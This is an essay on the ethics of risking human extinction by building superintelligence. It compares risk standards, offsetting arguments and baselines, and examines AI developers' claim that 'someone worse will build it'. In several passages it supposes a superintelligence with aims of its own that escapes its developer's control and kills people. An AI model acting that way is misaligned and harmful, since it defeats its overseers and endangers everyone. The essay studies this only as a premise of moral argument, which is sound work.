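In 1999, some people feared that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York could destroy the Earth. They worried it might produce a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the matter around it until nothing was left of the planet. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible. They also argued that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout space, yet the Moon has survived 4.5 billion years.

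This works like the argument from humanity's survival. One group used the observed rate of exploding stars to put an upper limit of one in 50 million on the risk over the collider's ten-year life. Kent multiplied that by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He thought no government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Another group's first draft called a limit of about one in 10,000 "a comfortable margin of error". Kent stressed that these figures were upper limits and that the real risk might well be zero, but limits that high could not show that the experiment was safe.

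Natural particle collisions may not have been a perfect match for those in the collider. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts Kent's point that strangelets lasting between a millionth of a second and a million years could destroy the Earth if the collider made them. Almost none of those made in space, however, would last long enough to have a visible effect. The paper adds that such gaps in the evidence don't mean the danger was high. Nature has been colliding particles for billions of years, but as far as anyone knows it has never produced a superintelligence, so there is no comparable natural experiment for judging that risk.

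People have also used natural risk to decide how much artificial risk is acceptable. Some officials at Brookhaven and the European laboratory CERN discussed an "asteroid test", which would accept an artificial extinction risk smaller than the risk from asteroids, about one in a billion per year. Kent disagreed with this test, though he knew thoughtful people who found it reasonable. Everybody alive will probably die of natural causes within 120 years, but that would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year. The test also assumes that people can't reduce the risk from asteroids or don't need to.

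Kent proposed a much stricter standard. British rules for nuclear waste allowed at most a one-in-a-million annual risk of an accident that would typically kill about five people. Limiting the risk of human extinction to the same expected number of deaths gives a maximum of about one in 10^15 per year. Kent thought there was a respectable case for an even lower limit to protect future generations, though he conceded that counting the benefits of an experiment might justify a looser one.

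*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) proposes developing AI slowly enough to reduce its existential risk to a negligible level, such as below 0.001% per century. The paper doesn't derive this figure from natural risk, but comparing the two is useful.

| Standard | Chance per century | Expected deaths per century among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on natural extinction risk | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 to 8 million |
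| Hendrycks and colleagues' example for AI | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 |
| Asteroid test | 1 in 10 million | 800 |
| Kent's limit from radiation rules | 1 in 10 trillion | 0.0008 |

The proposal for AI is at least ten times stricter than the upper bound on natural risk, but a hundred times looser than the asteroid test. Even at that level it would be very demanding, because humanity faces other dangers while it waits. If the background risk is 0.1% a century and a safe superintelligence would halve it, two years of delay would add as much risk as the standard allows AI to impose. With Ord's 9% a century, eight days would be enough. Hendrycks and his co-authors answer people who worry that delay would put distant galaxies out of humanity's reach, but they do not address the background risk during the delay in the same passage. Someone who accepts decades of delay to reach 0.001% must therefore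 think that the background risk is very low, that AI would do little to reduce it, or that imposed risks are many times worse than other risks.

### Whether psychology explains the difference away

People may object to imposed risks simply because they react more strongly to harm with a human cause. *Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards* (Siegrist and Sütterlin, 2014) reports four experiments on this. One concerned an oil leak that killed more than 1,200 birds. The oil came from a drilling platform in one description and from natural cracks in the seabed in the other (Siegrist, 2018, presentation). People judged the same outcome to be worse when humans had caused it. Participants also rated nuclear power more negatively than solar power when given identical information about the risks.

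Siegrist and Sütterlin attribute this to a mental shortcut in which people's feelings about a hazard affect how they interpret new facts about it. Later research similarly found that people's judgments of a hurricane's consequences depended partly on whether they blamed climate change for it, although the victims suffer the same either way.

These results are a good reason to distrust the feeling that extinction by AI would be a worse *outcome* than extinction by asteroid. But they don't show that judging the *acts* differently is a mistake. An oil company that kills 1,200 birds can be guilty of negligence, even if oil leaking naturally from the seabed would kill just as many. The participants may have let their disapproval of the company affect their view of the damage, or assumed that a careless company would have more spills.

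*The Paralysis of Deontology?* offers a more threatening explanation. It conjectures that rules against harming people mostly reflect how noticeable the harm is, since a victim we can see seems to matter more than a distant, unknown one. If so, the rules have no better basis when the victim is nearby. The oil-spill experiment did not test this conjecture. A better test would describe people like the astronomer and the physicist, with the same knowledge, motive and 1% risk, and have participants judge whether each had acted wrongly rather than how bad the result would be.

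## Added risk and net change in risk as moral tests

Suppose that without advanced AI, humanity has a 3% chance of dying out this century. Building it carries a 2% risk of extinction during the transition, but if the transition goes well, the risk for the rest of the century falls to 0.5%. Someone who objects to imposed risks will object to the 2%, while someone who cares only about the total risk will point out that it has fallen from 3% to about 2.5%.

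These two people are using different tests. The added-risk test is to judge an act by the risk it creates, without credit for risks it removes. The net-change test is to judge it by the difference between total risk with it and total risk without it. If b is the background risk over the century, t is the transition risk and r is the risk that remains after a successful transition, then:

- Added risk = t
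- Net change = [1 − (1 − t)(1 − r)] − b

The product (1 − t)(1 − r) is the chance of surviving both the transition and the rest of the century. In the example it is 0.98 × 0.995, or 97.51%, so the total risk with AI is 2.49%. That is about half a percentage point below 3%, so building passes the net-change test. It fails the added-risk test if the limit is below 2%, including zero. With eight billion people alive, the transition accounts for 160 million expected deaths, but total expected deaths fall by about 41 million.

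Setting the net change to zero gives the break-even transition risk:

t* = (b − r) / (1 − r)

Here the break-even point is 0.025 / 0.995, or about 2.5%. (It is close to the total risk with AI only by coincidence.) When the risks are small, dividing by 1 − r changes the result very little, so AI can add roughly as much risk as it removes without raising the total. If AI removes no risk, the break-even point is zero, and if it makes the other dangers worse, no transition risk is low enough to break even. The same formula gives the 4.9% in the earlier example with a background hazard of 0.1% a year.

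Passing the net-change test means only that building is safer than never building. Waiting twenty years might be safer still.

### Whether each person could accept the gamble in advance

The net-change test seems fair to everyone. In the example, each person's chance of avoiding extinction this century rises from 97% to 97.5%, so nobody has to lose for others to gain.

Johann Frick develops this kind of argument within contractualism, the view, associated with T. M. Scanlon, that an act is right only if it can be justified to each person it affects. Contractualists don't let many small benefits add up to outweigh one person's terrible loss. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) describes Frick's main case, in which a virus will kill a million children. One vaccine would save them all but paralyse one of each child's legs. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and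 a 0.1% chance of death.

About 1,000 children will die if doctors use the risky vaccine. But if each child values a healthy life at 10, life with a paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0, the risky vaccine is worth 9.99 to each of them and the safe one 8. Whoever dies, the doctors can say that they did what was best for that child, given what they knew. Scanlon at first judged such choices by their outcomes, which rules out the risky vaccine because some child will almost certainly die of it. He later changed his mind and credited Frick.

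Rüger thinks Frick's argument goes wrong when people don't know who the victim will be. In Rüger's example, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes and will either shoot at the one weak box, killing the person inside, or shoot at the other 25, leaving each person in them permanently disfigured, with a life worth 9.5 instead of 10. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, under contractualism you should save her. But if the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a one-in-26 chance of being in the weak one, and each has better prospects if the villain shoots at it (about 9.62 against 9.52). Rüger doesn't see why making the glass opaque should make it right to have someone killed.

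His objection has less force against the AI example. One hostage is certain to die if the villain shoots at the weak box, and the only uncertainty is which one. The transition to superintelligence has a 98% chance of killing nobody and a 2% chance of killing everyone, so it doesn't sacrifice an unlucky minority.

Even judging by outcomes might not rule out developing superintelligence. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, defends this approach but thinks it gives potential victims a veto only when it is nearly certain that somebody will suffer the harm. A 2% chance falls far short of that. Smaller harms might meet the condition, since deaths from accidents or misuse on the way to superintelligence could be almost certain. But Endörfer also accepts that an activity may cause some deaths if stopping it would cause more, as when ambulances ignore traffic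 rules.

Endörfer objects to judging by prospects mainly because of what it implies about compensation. Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies, loses an arm when debris falls from an aeroplane. The chance of this was one in a million, and $500,000 would make up for the injury. Before anyone is hurt, a promise to pay each victim $500,000 is worth fifty cents to each person under the flight path. Someone who looks only at prospects therefore has no reason to prefer that promise to giving everyone fifty cents in advance and victims nothing more. Endörfer finds it callous to tell Jeb that the fifty cents he already received was his compensation.

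Nobody can compensate anyone after an extinction, so any compensation has to come beforehand. Under the net-change test, that compensation is a lower risk of dying from other causes. The lower risk is worth something in advance, but people whom a superintelligence then killed would get nothing from it.

*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes a third view, which discounts people's complaints by objective risk but not by mere ignorance. This could matter a great deal for AI. Engineers might put the transition risk at 2% because they can't tell whether a finished design is sure to kill everyone or sure not to. The 2% would then measure only their ignorance, and everybody might have a full complaint against a design that is in fact deadly. Frick and Rüger both think the distinction between objective risk and ignorance makes no moral difference. It is also hard to see how anyone could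 follow the third view without already knowing whether the design is deadly.

### Who gains from the exchange

The claim that everyone's chance improves holds for the century as a whole, but most people alive now won't live through all of it. Humanity would face the transition risk at the start, but the benefit of a lower background risk would build up slowly. The table shows a person's risk of dying in an extinction if the background risk and the remaining risk are each spread evenly over the century.

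| Years of life left | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| 50 | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| 80 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 2.5% |

In this example, building AI lowers a person's extinction risk only if they have more than about 79 years left to live. It therefore lowers the risk for small children but more than triples it for their grandparents. The grandparents might still accept it for the children's sake, or because they expect other benefits, such as the longer lives in Bostrom's model, but not because it reduces their own extinction risk.

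Christian Barry and Garrett Cullity describe a case in which pleasure boats poison two rivers, each of which supplies a different town. Someone goes boating on one river and removes as much poison from the other as the boat added. John, Askell and Wilkinson use the case in *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting* to argue that a benefit to one group doesn't justify a risk to another. The town on the first river has become less safe, and its residents can fairly ask why they should bear more risk in exchange for the other town's cleaner water.

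The AI example is less clear-cut, because the old and the young face the same risks while both are alive. More people would also gain if the background risk were higher. If it were 9% over the century, with the other figures unchanged, anyone with about 23 years left would gain.

### Consent and the quality of the estimates

People can object to a gamble they never agreed to, even if it improves their odds, just as a patient can object if her surgeon operates without asking her. This problem doesn't arise in Frick's vaccine case because an adult has to choose for the children.

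Endörfer describes someone who loads five rounds into a six-chambered gun, aims at a stranger's legs, pulls the trigger and then fully compensates the stranger for any injury. This is wrong however generous the payment, because it expresses disregard for the stranger's standing. Endörfer quotes Peter Railton's worry that compensation could become "a fee that frees one from the obligation of consulting others". A company doesn't gain the authority to decide for the public by calculating that the public would benefit.

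The company may also have done the calculation badly, or in its own favour. The added-risk test needs only an estimate of the transition risk, while the net-change test also needs estimates of the background risk and the remaining risk. Suppose each of the three figures in the example is off by about a fifth in the company's favour. The true background risk is then 2.5%, the transition risk 2.4% and the remaining risk 0.6%. Building raises the total risk from 2.5% to 3.0%, although the company calculated a fall. Expert estimates of these risks differ by far more than a fifth, so it would be reasonable to insist on independent estimates and a wide margin.

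Another objection is that people would definitely face the transition risk, whereas the protection is speculative. If AI has only a 50% chance of delivering the protection and otherwise leaves the background risk at 3%, the total risk with AI is about 3.7%, and building AI fails both tests. The protection would need about a 79% chance of working for the total risk to be no higher with AI than without it.

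Defenders of the net-change test can reply that this is a reason to use honest estimates in the formula, not to reject it. That seems right about the arithmetic, but it doesn't answer the objection that some acts are wrong even if they lower total risk, because the person doing them might harm somebody.

### Raising a risk and killing someone

Byrne argues in *Increasing the Risk That Someone Will Die Without Increasing the Risk That You Will Kill Them* that offsetting can cancel some wrongs but not others. In his Roulette case, a gunslinger is determined to play Russian roulette with Ben, using four bullets and an eight-chambered revolver. Annie secretly swaps the revolver for one with six chambers, which raises Ben's risk of death from one half to two thirds. The gunslinger fires and Ben dies. Annie didn't kill him, and there was never any risk that she would, but she did a terrible thing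 to him by making his death more likely.

In Roulette Offset, Annie swaps the revolvers and steals a bullet. The gunslinger's revolver now has three bullets in six chambers, so Ben's risk is back to one half. If Ben dies, Byrne thinks Annie hasn't wronged him, because he was in no more danger than if she had done nothing.

Suppose that Annie fires a bullet into the air and stops someone else from doing the same. Ben, who is walking nearby, is in no more danger than before, but Annie's bullet hits and kills him. She has clearly wronged him, and Byrne thinks this would be true even if she had prevented four other shots.

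Byrne's explanation is that mere risk is like money in a bank account. If a donor pays $1,000 into a charity's account and later hacks in and removes $1,000, it makes no sense to say that the charity still has the donor's dollars. Similarly, no part of Ben's one-half risk in Roulette Offset is Annie's. But if Annie's own bullet kills Ben, his death is her doing, even if she stopped other bullets.

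But wronging someone can be permissible. If a villain had kidnapped Annie's children and demanded the eight-chambered revolver as ransom, she might be justified in swapping it, though Byrne thinks she would still wrong Ben. He also leaves open whether a gamble wrongs anyone if nobody is hurt. His argument can therefore establish that lowering other risks doesn't cancel the wrong of killing people, but not that risking their deaths is never permissible.

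### What kind of act building a deadly AI would be

Byrne doesn't discuss AI, but his hard cases suggest how to apply the distinction. A gunslinger is practising with blanks, and Annie secretly swaps one for a live round. If that round kills Ben, Byrne thinks Annie has killed him, even though someone else pulled the trigger and even if the gun also held fifty thousand blanks. But if Annie steals a cyclist's helmet and he dies when a car hits him, she probably hasn't killed him. Cyclists could already die that way, so she only increased the risk, whereas with the live round she created it.

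A superintelligence cannot kill anyone until someone builds it, so a company that built the first one and lost control of it would have created the danger, much as Annie did with the live round. If everyone died, the company would have killed them. Neither the low probability of that outcome nor the pandemics that the system might have prevented would be a defence.

If a company built a superintelligence with aims of its own and the superintelligence killed people, the company couldn't escape blame by saying it had only raised the risk, just as a person who lets a tiger loose in a school can't escape blame by pointing at the tiger. Annie did only raise the risk when she swapped revolvers, because the gunslinger was already there and determined to shoot, but the company would have made the killer.

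A company whose own system kills people can't excuse itself by pointing to rivals, just as the shooter in the falling-bullet case isn't excused by the fact that someone else was about to shoot too. A firm that sells chips to several AI developers has a better excuse because, like Annie with the revolvers, it raises the chance of a disaster that others would cause. On Byrne's view, it could perhaps offset that added risk by paying for work that makes those developers' systems safer.

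A developer whose model is misused may only be increasing an existing risk. Terrorists could try to make pathogens before AI existed, and a developer whose model helps them could offset the added risk by screening DNA orders. But if the attack would have been impossible without AI, the developer is closer to having created a new way to die. Byrne's distinction therefore supports the net-change test more strongly for many kinds of misuse than for a loss of control. However, he calls his handling of the hard cases tentative, and they don't settle exactly what counts as a new way to die.

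An offset also has to come at the right time. In Double Roulette, Annie steals two bullets from one gunslinger, who then fires at Ben and misses. Later that day she gives a second gunslinger a more dangerous revolver, and he kills Ben. Her two acts together leave Ben's risk for the day at 75%, where it started, yet Byrne thinks she has wronged him. Byrne compares this with a charity shop. If Annie leaves $10 and takes a $10 dress on the same visit, she has bought the dress, but if she leaves the money on Monday and takes the dress on Friday, she has made a donation and then stolen a dress.

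Under Byrne's proposed rule, Annie must both raise and lower the risk before anyone pulls a trigger. Building superintelligence seems to fail this test, because humanity would face the transition first and get the protection only if it survived. A defender could answer that building superintelligence raises and lowers the risk in a single act. But an AI company certainly couldn't excuse a new danger by pointing to vaccines it had helped develop years earlier.

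### Whether removing one danger can pay for another

Deigan (2021), in *Offsetting Harm*, reaches a similar limit with a different argument. In Deigan's example, someone is about to receive a painful shock from a machine, and each weight on a scale makes the shock worse. A bystander who adds a one-pound weight and removes a different one does nothing wrong. But a bystander who stops the machine and then gives the victim an equal shock acts wrongly, although the victim feels the same pain either way. Deigan concludes that people can make up for adding to a harm only by reducing that same harm.

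If Deigan is right, a company can't make up for creating a risk of extinction from AI by lowering the risk of extinction from a pandemic. He admits that it is hard to explain why swapping one harm for an identical one should matter so much. He also assumes that preventing something much worse can justify doing harm, and preventing 41 million expected deaths might meet that standard.

John and colleagues are more sceptical of offsetting than either Byrne or Deigan. Byrne thinks people can offset their carbon emissions, because emissions only raise the risk of bad weather. John and colleagues reply that emitting carbon in one place and capturing it in another changes the weather in unpredictable ways, so that different people die. They compare this with an arsonist who burns down a house with a family of six inside and then pays for fire safety abroad, preventing at least as many deaths. They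 go on to argue that the following five claims can't all be true:

1. For at least one wrong act, preventing similar harm to other people makes the act permissible.
2. Some wrongs are too serious for any offset.
3. If an offset can excuse one wrong, some offset can excuse a wrong that is only negligibly worse.
4. If one wrong is at least as serious as a second, and the second is at least as serious as a third, then the first is at least as serious as the third.
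5. Between any two wrongs that clearly differ in seriousness, there is a possible wrong in between.

If a donation can excuse some minor wrong, then by the third claim a large enough donation can excuse a very slightly worse one. Repeating this step enough times implies that a donation can excuse arson and murder, which contradicts the second claim. John and colleagues think the best solution is to give up the first claim and accept that no offset of this kind ever works.

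The third claim seems the weakest. Arguments by tiny steps can also seem to prove that a man with a full head of hair is bald, and most people conclude only that the boundary is vague. But someone who says the same about permissible risk still has to explain why a risk to eight billion lives falls on the permissible side of the boundary.

John and colleagues also offer a case against judging an act only by its effect on people's prospects. A mercenary fires into the air above a crowd, knowing that the falling bullets will kill several people. She then regrets it and throws her bulletproof vest into the crowd. Nobody knows whom the bullets will hit or who will pick up the vest, and each person's risk of death is no higher than before she fired. She has still acted wrongly, so an act can be wrong even if, together with its offset, it leaves everyone's prospects no worse.

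Unlike the mercenary, AI developers don't intend to kill anyone, and their gamble will probably kill nobody. More importantly, she could have thrown the vest without firing. Deigan makes the same point with a doctor, who may amputate a patient's leg if that is the only way to save the patient's life, but may not amputate it for personal gain and then save the patient with an unrelated operation. John and colleagues likewise doubt that an act counts as offsetting if the benefit depends on doing the harm, and would call such an act choosing the lesser evil.

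The net-change test is much easier to defend if only superintelligence can bring the 3% risk down to 0.5%. Suppose instead that vaccines, air filters and narrow AI tools could bring it down to 1% without any transition risk. Superintelligence would then reduce the risk by only another 0.5 percentage points. The break-even transition risk would be about 0.5%, and building it with a 2% transition risk would fail the net-change test as well.

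## The choice of baseline

A company that wants to build superintelligence says that if it joins the race, humanity's risk of extinction this century will be 18%. Whether joining would make the world safer depends on what the risk would be if the company stayed out. If it would be 20%, joining lowers the risk by two percentage points, but if it would be 3%, joining makes extinction six times as likely.

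The net-change test therefore gives no answer without a baseline, the situation we compare an act with to judge how much risk it adds or removes. When humanity makes a single decision about AI, the obvious baseline is a world in which nobody builds it. But a company has rivals, and whether it may go ahead depends a great deal on whether its baseline includes them.

### Four baselines for a polluted river

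Barry and Cullity (2021), in *Offsetting and Risk Imposition*, ask whether people can make a risky act permissible by pairing it with an act that removes as much risk. They think this works only sometimes, and they use four baselines to say when. The acts taken together must not impose an excessive risk on anyone relative to any of the four baselines.

Barry and Cullity discuss cases in which motorboats leak a toxin into a river above a town. In *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, Berkey specifies that each trip releases 100 units of toxin, enough to cause one expected death from cancer. Suppose a boater also runs an extractor that removes 100 units. The Standard baseline is the risk the town would face if he neither took the trip nor ran the extractor. Compared with that baseline, he adds no risk, and Barry and Cullity think he imposes no undue risk.

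The extractor may not remove the same toxin the boat released, so different people may fall ill. Barry and Cullity, in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, compare this to shaking the bag before a lottery that decides who will suffer some harm. Shaking it probably changes who loses, but it doesn't worsen anyone's odds. The relevant odds are those supported by the boater's evidence, including evidence he can reasonably be expected to have, so a hunch that the extractor works isn't enough.

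In another case, the town pays the boater to remove 100 units. He removes them and then goes boating, which puts 100 units back. Against the Standard baseline, there is no change, but the town paid for cleaner water and did not get it. The Moralized baseline includes any risk reduction that a person already owes and leaves out the person's other acts. Against this baseline, the boat trip adds one expected death.

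In a third case, a neighbour, Ned, plans to go boating without an extractor. The boater pays Ned to stay at home and goes boating himself. The town gets 100 units of toxin either way, and the boater had no duty to pay Ned, so neither baseline gives a reason to object to his trip. Barry and Cullity still think he acts wrongly. Their Attributional baseline excludes both Ned's trip and everything the boater does, so all 100 units count as the boater's. In effect, people get credit for removing toxin from the river but not for stopping someone else from adding it.

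The Combined baseline is for cases that mix these features. If the town had paid the boater to extract toxin and the boater had also paid Ned to stay at home, the baseline would include the extraction the boater owed and leave out both boat trips.

### Whether preventing someone else's pollution should count

Berkey accepts the Standard and Moralized baselines but thinks the Attributional one is too strict. In his main example, the river already contains 1,000 units of toxin. The boater can remove 100 units for $100, pay Ned $50 to cancel his trip, or pay Ned and spend another $50 removing 50 units.

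| What the boater does, besides boating | Cost | Toxin left in the river | Permissible for Barry and Cullity? | Permissible for Berkey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes 100 units | $100 | 1,100 units | Yes | No |
| Pays Ned | $50 | 1,100 units | No | No |
| Pays Ned and removes 50 units | $100 | 1,050 units | No | Yes |

Paying Ned and extracting is the best option for the people downstream, because it leaves the least toxin, and it costs the boater no more than extracting alone. But the Attributional baseline rules it out, because it leaves 1,050 units of toxin and there would be only 1,000 without either boat. The baseline does allow the boater to extract without paying Ned, which is worse for the town. Berkey finds this implausible, and he seems right.

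Berkey instead proposes that nobody should be able to make a risky activity cheaper for themselves by taking advantage of somebody else's plan to do wrong. The boater must therefore spend at least what removing all his own toxin would cost, in whatever way leaves the town safest. If extractors didn't exist, nobody could justify boating for pleasure on this river, even by paying Ned to stay at home.

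He does allow that one person's bad intentions can sometimes permit an act that would otherwise be wrong, such as a bystander using force against a would-be murderer. But the victim's interests justify the bystander's force, whereas the boater only wants a pleasant afternoon.

In *No Special Morality for Carbon Emitting*, Hill thinks Barry and Cullity are too lenient even about the boater with the extractor. He imagines a gun with a switch that dissolves bullets other people have already fired. Someone curious about how the gun works fires it recklessly beside a crowd and leaves the switch on long enough to save one person for each person killed. If the extractor excuses the boater, this shooter seems to be excused for the same reason.

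Barry and Cullity could answer that flipping the switch takes no effort, so the shooter owed it to the crowd anyway and can't count it as an offset. Hill replies that running the extractor is just as easy, so the boater owed that too. Either way, he thinks, people shouldn't create a serious risk for a trivial benefit they could have got elsewhere. Byrne, who distinguished raising a risk from killing someone, likewise thinks that a boater whose own toxin poisons someone has wronged that person, however much toxin the boater filters out.

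### A developer with careless rivals

These papers are about boats, guns and carbon emissions. The following application to AI is not from them, and its numbers are invented. Suppose the risk of human extinction this century is 3% if nobody builds superintelligence and 20% if several companies race to build it. A more careful developer is deciding whether to join the race. The risk is 18% if it joins, and 17% if it builds nothing and only does the safety work it owes.

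| Baseline | Situation for comparison | Risk in that situation | Change if the developer joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Rivals race and the developer does nothing | 20% | −2 points |
| Moralized | Rivals race and the developer does only the safety work it owes | 17% | +1 point |
| Attributional | Nobody builds | 3% | +15 points |
| Combined | Nobody builds and the developer does the safety work it owes | 3% | +15 points |

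The Combined figure assumes that safety work makes no difference if nobody is building anything dangerous. With eight billion people alive, the developer can claim to prevent 160 million expected deaths on the Standard baseline but is responsible for 1.2 billion on the Attributional baseline, even if everyone in the dispute agrees on every probability.

The Moralized result depends on what the developer owes. A company that raised money or hired researchers by promising to make AI safer is rather like the boater the town paid. A new company may have made no promises, but Hill gives reason to think that anyone who can greatly reduce a danger with little sacrifice should do so. This is a problem for a developer that boasts about its safety research, because the more good the research would do and the less sacrifice it would require, the more likely the developer is to owe it whether or not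 it builds superintelligence.

The developer may reply that it can't do this research without building the most advanced systems itself. If so, it can't stay out and still reach 17%, and the two-point reduction may be the best it can achieve alone. Whether the research requires building these systems is one of the main factual disagreements behind the argument. Outside researchers can study many safety problems on other companies' models, but only if those companies give them access, and some dangers may appear first in systems that no outsider can examine.

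The Attributional result depends on how joining would lower the risk. If the developer takes customers and investment away from careless rivals so that they build less, it gets no credit, like the boater who pays Ned. If it invents safety methods that rivals then use in their own systems, it is more like the boater with the extractor. The rivals still build, but their systems are less dangerous, and the developer can count that improvement unless it owed those methods anyway.

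Leaving out *all* the rivals may also be too harsh on the developer. In the river case, Barry and Cullity leave out only Ned's trip, because Ned is the only person the boater stops. Suppose the developer would displace just one rival, and the risk without either of them would be 16%. Joining would then add two percentage points rather than 15.

Berkey's rule raises a different problem for the developer. The boater can remove as much toxin as he releases, but nobody has shown how to cancel the risk from a superintelligence without relying on what rivals would otherwise do. Building one therefore looks like boating when no extractors exist. The developer's best answer is that it resembles the bystander more than the boater, because it builds to protect people whom its rivals endanger. That would be easier to believe if the developer would build even at a loss. The answer also requires that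 staying out wouldn't protect people better, and in the table it would, if the developer can do its safety work without building.

### "If we don't build it, someone worse will"

In February, Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The previous version committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whether or not its competitors did the same. In the new policy, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem and argues that the combined risk from all developers is what matters to society.

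Anthropic also says that if one developer paused for safety while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic has therefore moved from a commitment resembling the added-risk test to reasoning that resembles the net-change test with a Standard baseline.

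Others describe the same motive less kindly. A September 2026 article in TheWrap about former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's warning quotes a description of the company as believing that nobody else will act responsibly, so it must build the technology itself despite the risk. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a cynic's version, in which developers assume that someone else will build superintelligence and decide they may as well get rich first. It says that such explanations often oversimplify people's psychology, but that this one may contain some truth.

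The cynic doesn't claim to be safer than his competitors. If the risk is 20% with or without him, joining adds no risk relative to the Standard baseline, so he passes the test, just as a boater who pays off Ned does. Most people would want a better justification from someone helping to build a machine that might kill everyone.

The careful developer does have a better argument for joining. If joining lowers the risk from 20% to 18%, refusing means 160 million more expected deaths, and the developer's clean conscience does nothing for the people who might die. A company at the frontier may also be able to show that safety measures are affordable, warn governments about dangers it sees early and argue for stricter rules. And if its rivals can't be stopped, objecting that the risk should have been 3% doesn't reduce it.

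However, joining could speed up the race. Another well-funded competitor may lead the others to release systems sooner, test them less and raise more money. If rivals behave as they would have anyway, joining lowers the risk from 20% to 18%. But if the developer's arrival makes them careless enough to add three points, the risk rises to 21%, which is higher than if it had stayed out. The developer would have to predict their reaction before joining, when it has strong reasons to hope they won't become careless.

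Staying out can influence rivals too. If a company publicly gave up a profitable business because the product might kill everyone, its rivals' employees and governments might take the danger more seriously. Suppose the risk falls to 3% if the company's refusal leads everyone to stop, and otherwise stays at 20%. A chance of about 12% that everyone stops would cancel the two-point advantage of joining. That's a lot to expect from one company's example, but the developer can't assume that the chance is zero.

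Every developer can claim to be more careful than the others. If five companies each claim to be more careful than the average of the other four, at least one of them is wrong, and the least careful company is unlikely to know that its claim is false. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* raises the concern that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequate countermeasures. It still considers it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain commitments it won't follow in practice.

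The five companies *could* all be right about the effect of their own participation. Each might do safety research that the others use, so that the risk would rise from 18% to 20% if any one of them left. The risk might nonetheless be 3% if all five stopped. Each company would then be correct that leaving on its own would make things worse, even though the five together had made extinction six times as likely.

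The argument is also harder to apply to the start of a race. The first company to build has no rivals yet, so it can only claim that it would be safer than the rivals it predicts, and by starting it may cause them to enter. Later companies can then truthfully point to a race that earlier ones created by acting on that prediction.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects to something else, which is that Anthropic abandoned earlier commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. He reports that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the changes, thinks specific commitments were a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. A broken promise matters here even if the new policy is wiser. If a company has promised to hold back, then holding back is something it owes, as the boater owed the town its extraction, and the Moralized baseline should include it.

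A developer that builds only because others will should be willing to stop if the others stop. It can say so publicly, specify what evidence would convince it that they had stopped, and support agreements to slow down. These steps would distinguish it from a company that wants to build superintelligence anyway and uses its rivals as a justification, though they wouldn't show that its probabilities were right.

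### One company, one country and everybody

Much of the disagreement arises because people have different decision-makers in mind. A company controls only its own actions. A government can stop every company in its territory but not those abroad, and humanity acting together could stop all of them. The next table adds an invented figure for a country with several of the leading companies.

| Who decides | Risk if they don't build | Risk if they build | Change |
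|---|---|---|---|
| The careful developer | 20% | 18% | −2 points |
| A country with several leading companies | 14% | 18% | +4 points |
| Humanity acting together | 3% | 18% | +15 points |

In this example, the careful developer could truthfully tell its government that its own work makes the world safer, and the government could still be right to shut down the whole national industry, because stopping several companies at once slows the race in a way that stopping one does not.

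The government's figure depends on what happens abroad. If foreign developers were much more reckless and just as fast, the risk after a national ban might be 19% instead of 14%, and the government could make the same excuse as the company. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne had this situation in mind when they said that a ban in Europe alone would hardly change the total danger. But governments can do more than companies to change the baseline, because they can negotiate with each other and control what their companies buy and sell.

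Humanity has no rival that will build superintelligence if it doesn't, so "someone else will" can't excuse a decision that everyone makes together. The comparison for that decision is between 18% and 3%. The Attributional baseline also gives the careful developer 3%, based on a judgment about what the developer can take credit for. For humanity, 3% is the risk that would actually remain if it didn't build superintelligence.

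Step 3 of the original objection, that no available option has zero extinction risk, is a claim about humanity's choice. If humanity abstained, it would still face the 3% background risk. A company that stays out faces a 20% risk, but 17 of those 20 percentage points come from other people building AI. Those 17 points are part of the danger that supporters of a ban want to prevent, rather than background risk.

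A company therefore can't use an argument about asteroids and pandemics to justify its own place in the race. It also can't easily combine that argument with the claim that its rivals will build superintelligence anyway. If they will, their superintelligence could provide the vaccines and other defences even if the company stayed out. The company could cite only the difference it would make, perhaps because its system would be more likely to work safely or would arrive sooner.

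In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger said that developers are frightened of what they are building and want something to defuse the race, but generally don't believe that can happen. He thinks they are mistaken. Training the largest systems takes huge numbers of computer chips and a lot of energy, and if nobody anywhere could get them, the race couldn't continue at anything like its current pace. If he is right, companies that treat their rivals' behaviour as fixed are leaving out an option that governments could create.

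Campaigners can make the reverse mistake of assuming that the risk would fall to 3% if they persuaded the careful developer to quit, even though its rivals would still be racing. With these numbers, the risk rises from 18% to 20% if the developer closes and its safety work stops, but falls to 17% if it closes and its researchers continue the safety work it was obliged to do.

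## Nuclear deterrence as a precedent

Governments with nuclear weapons reason about their rivals much as the careful developer does. They accept that keeping the weapons carries some risk of catastrophe, but they think giving them up unilaterally would be more dangerous. Many people who object to a small extinction risk from AI have lived under this policy all their lives, so supporters of superintelligence can fairly ask why they accept the nuclear risk but not the AI risk.

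### How governments came to accept the risk

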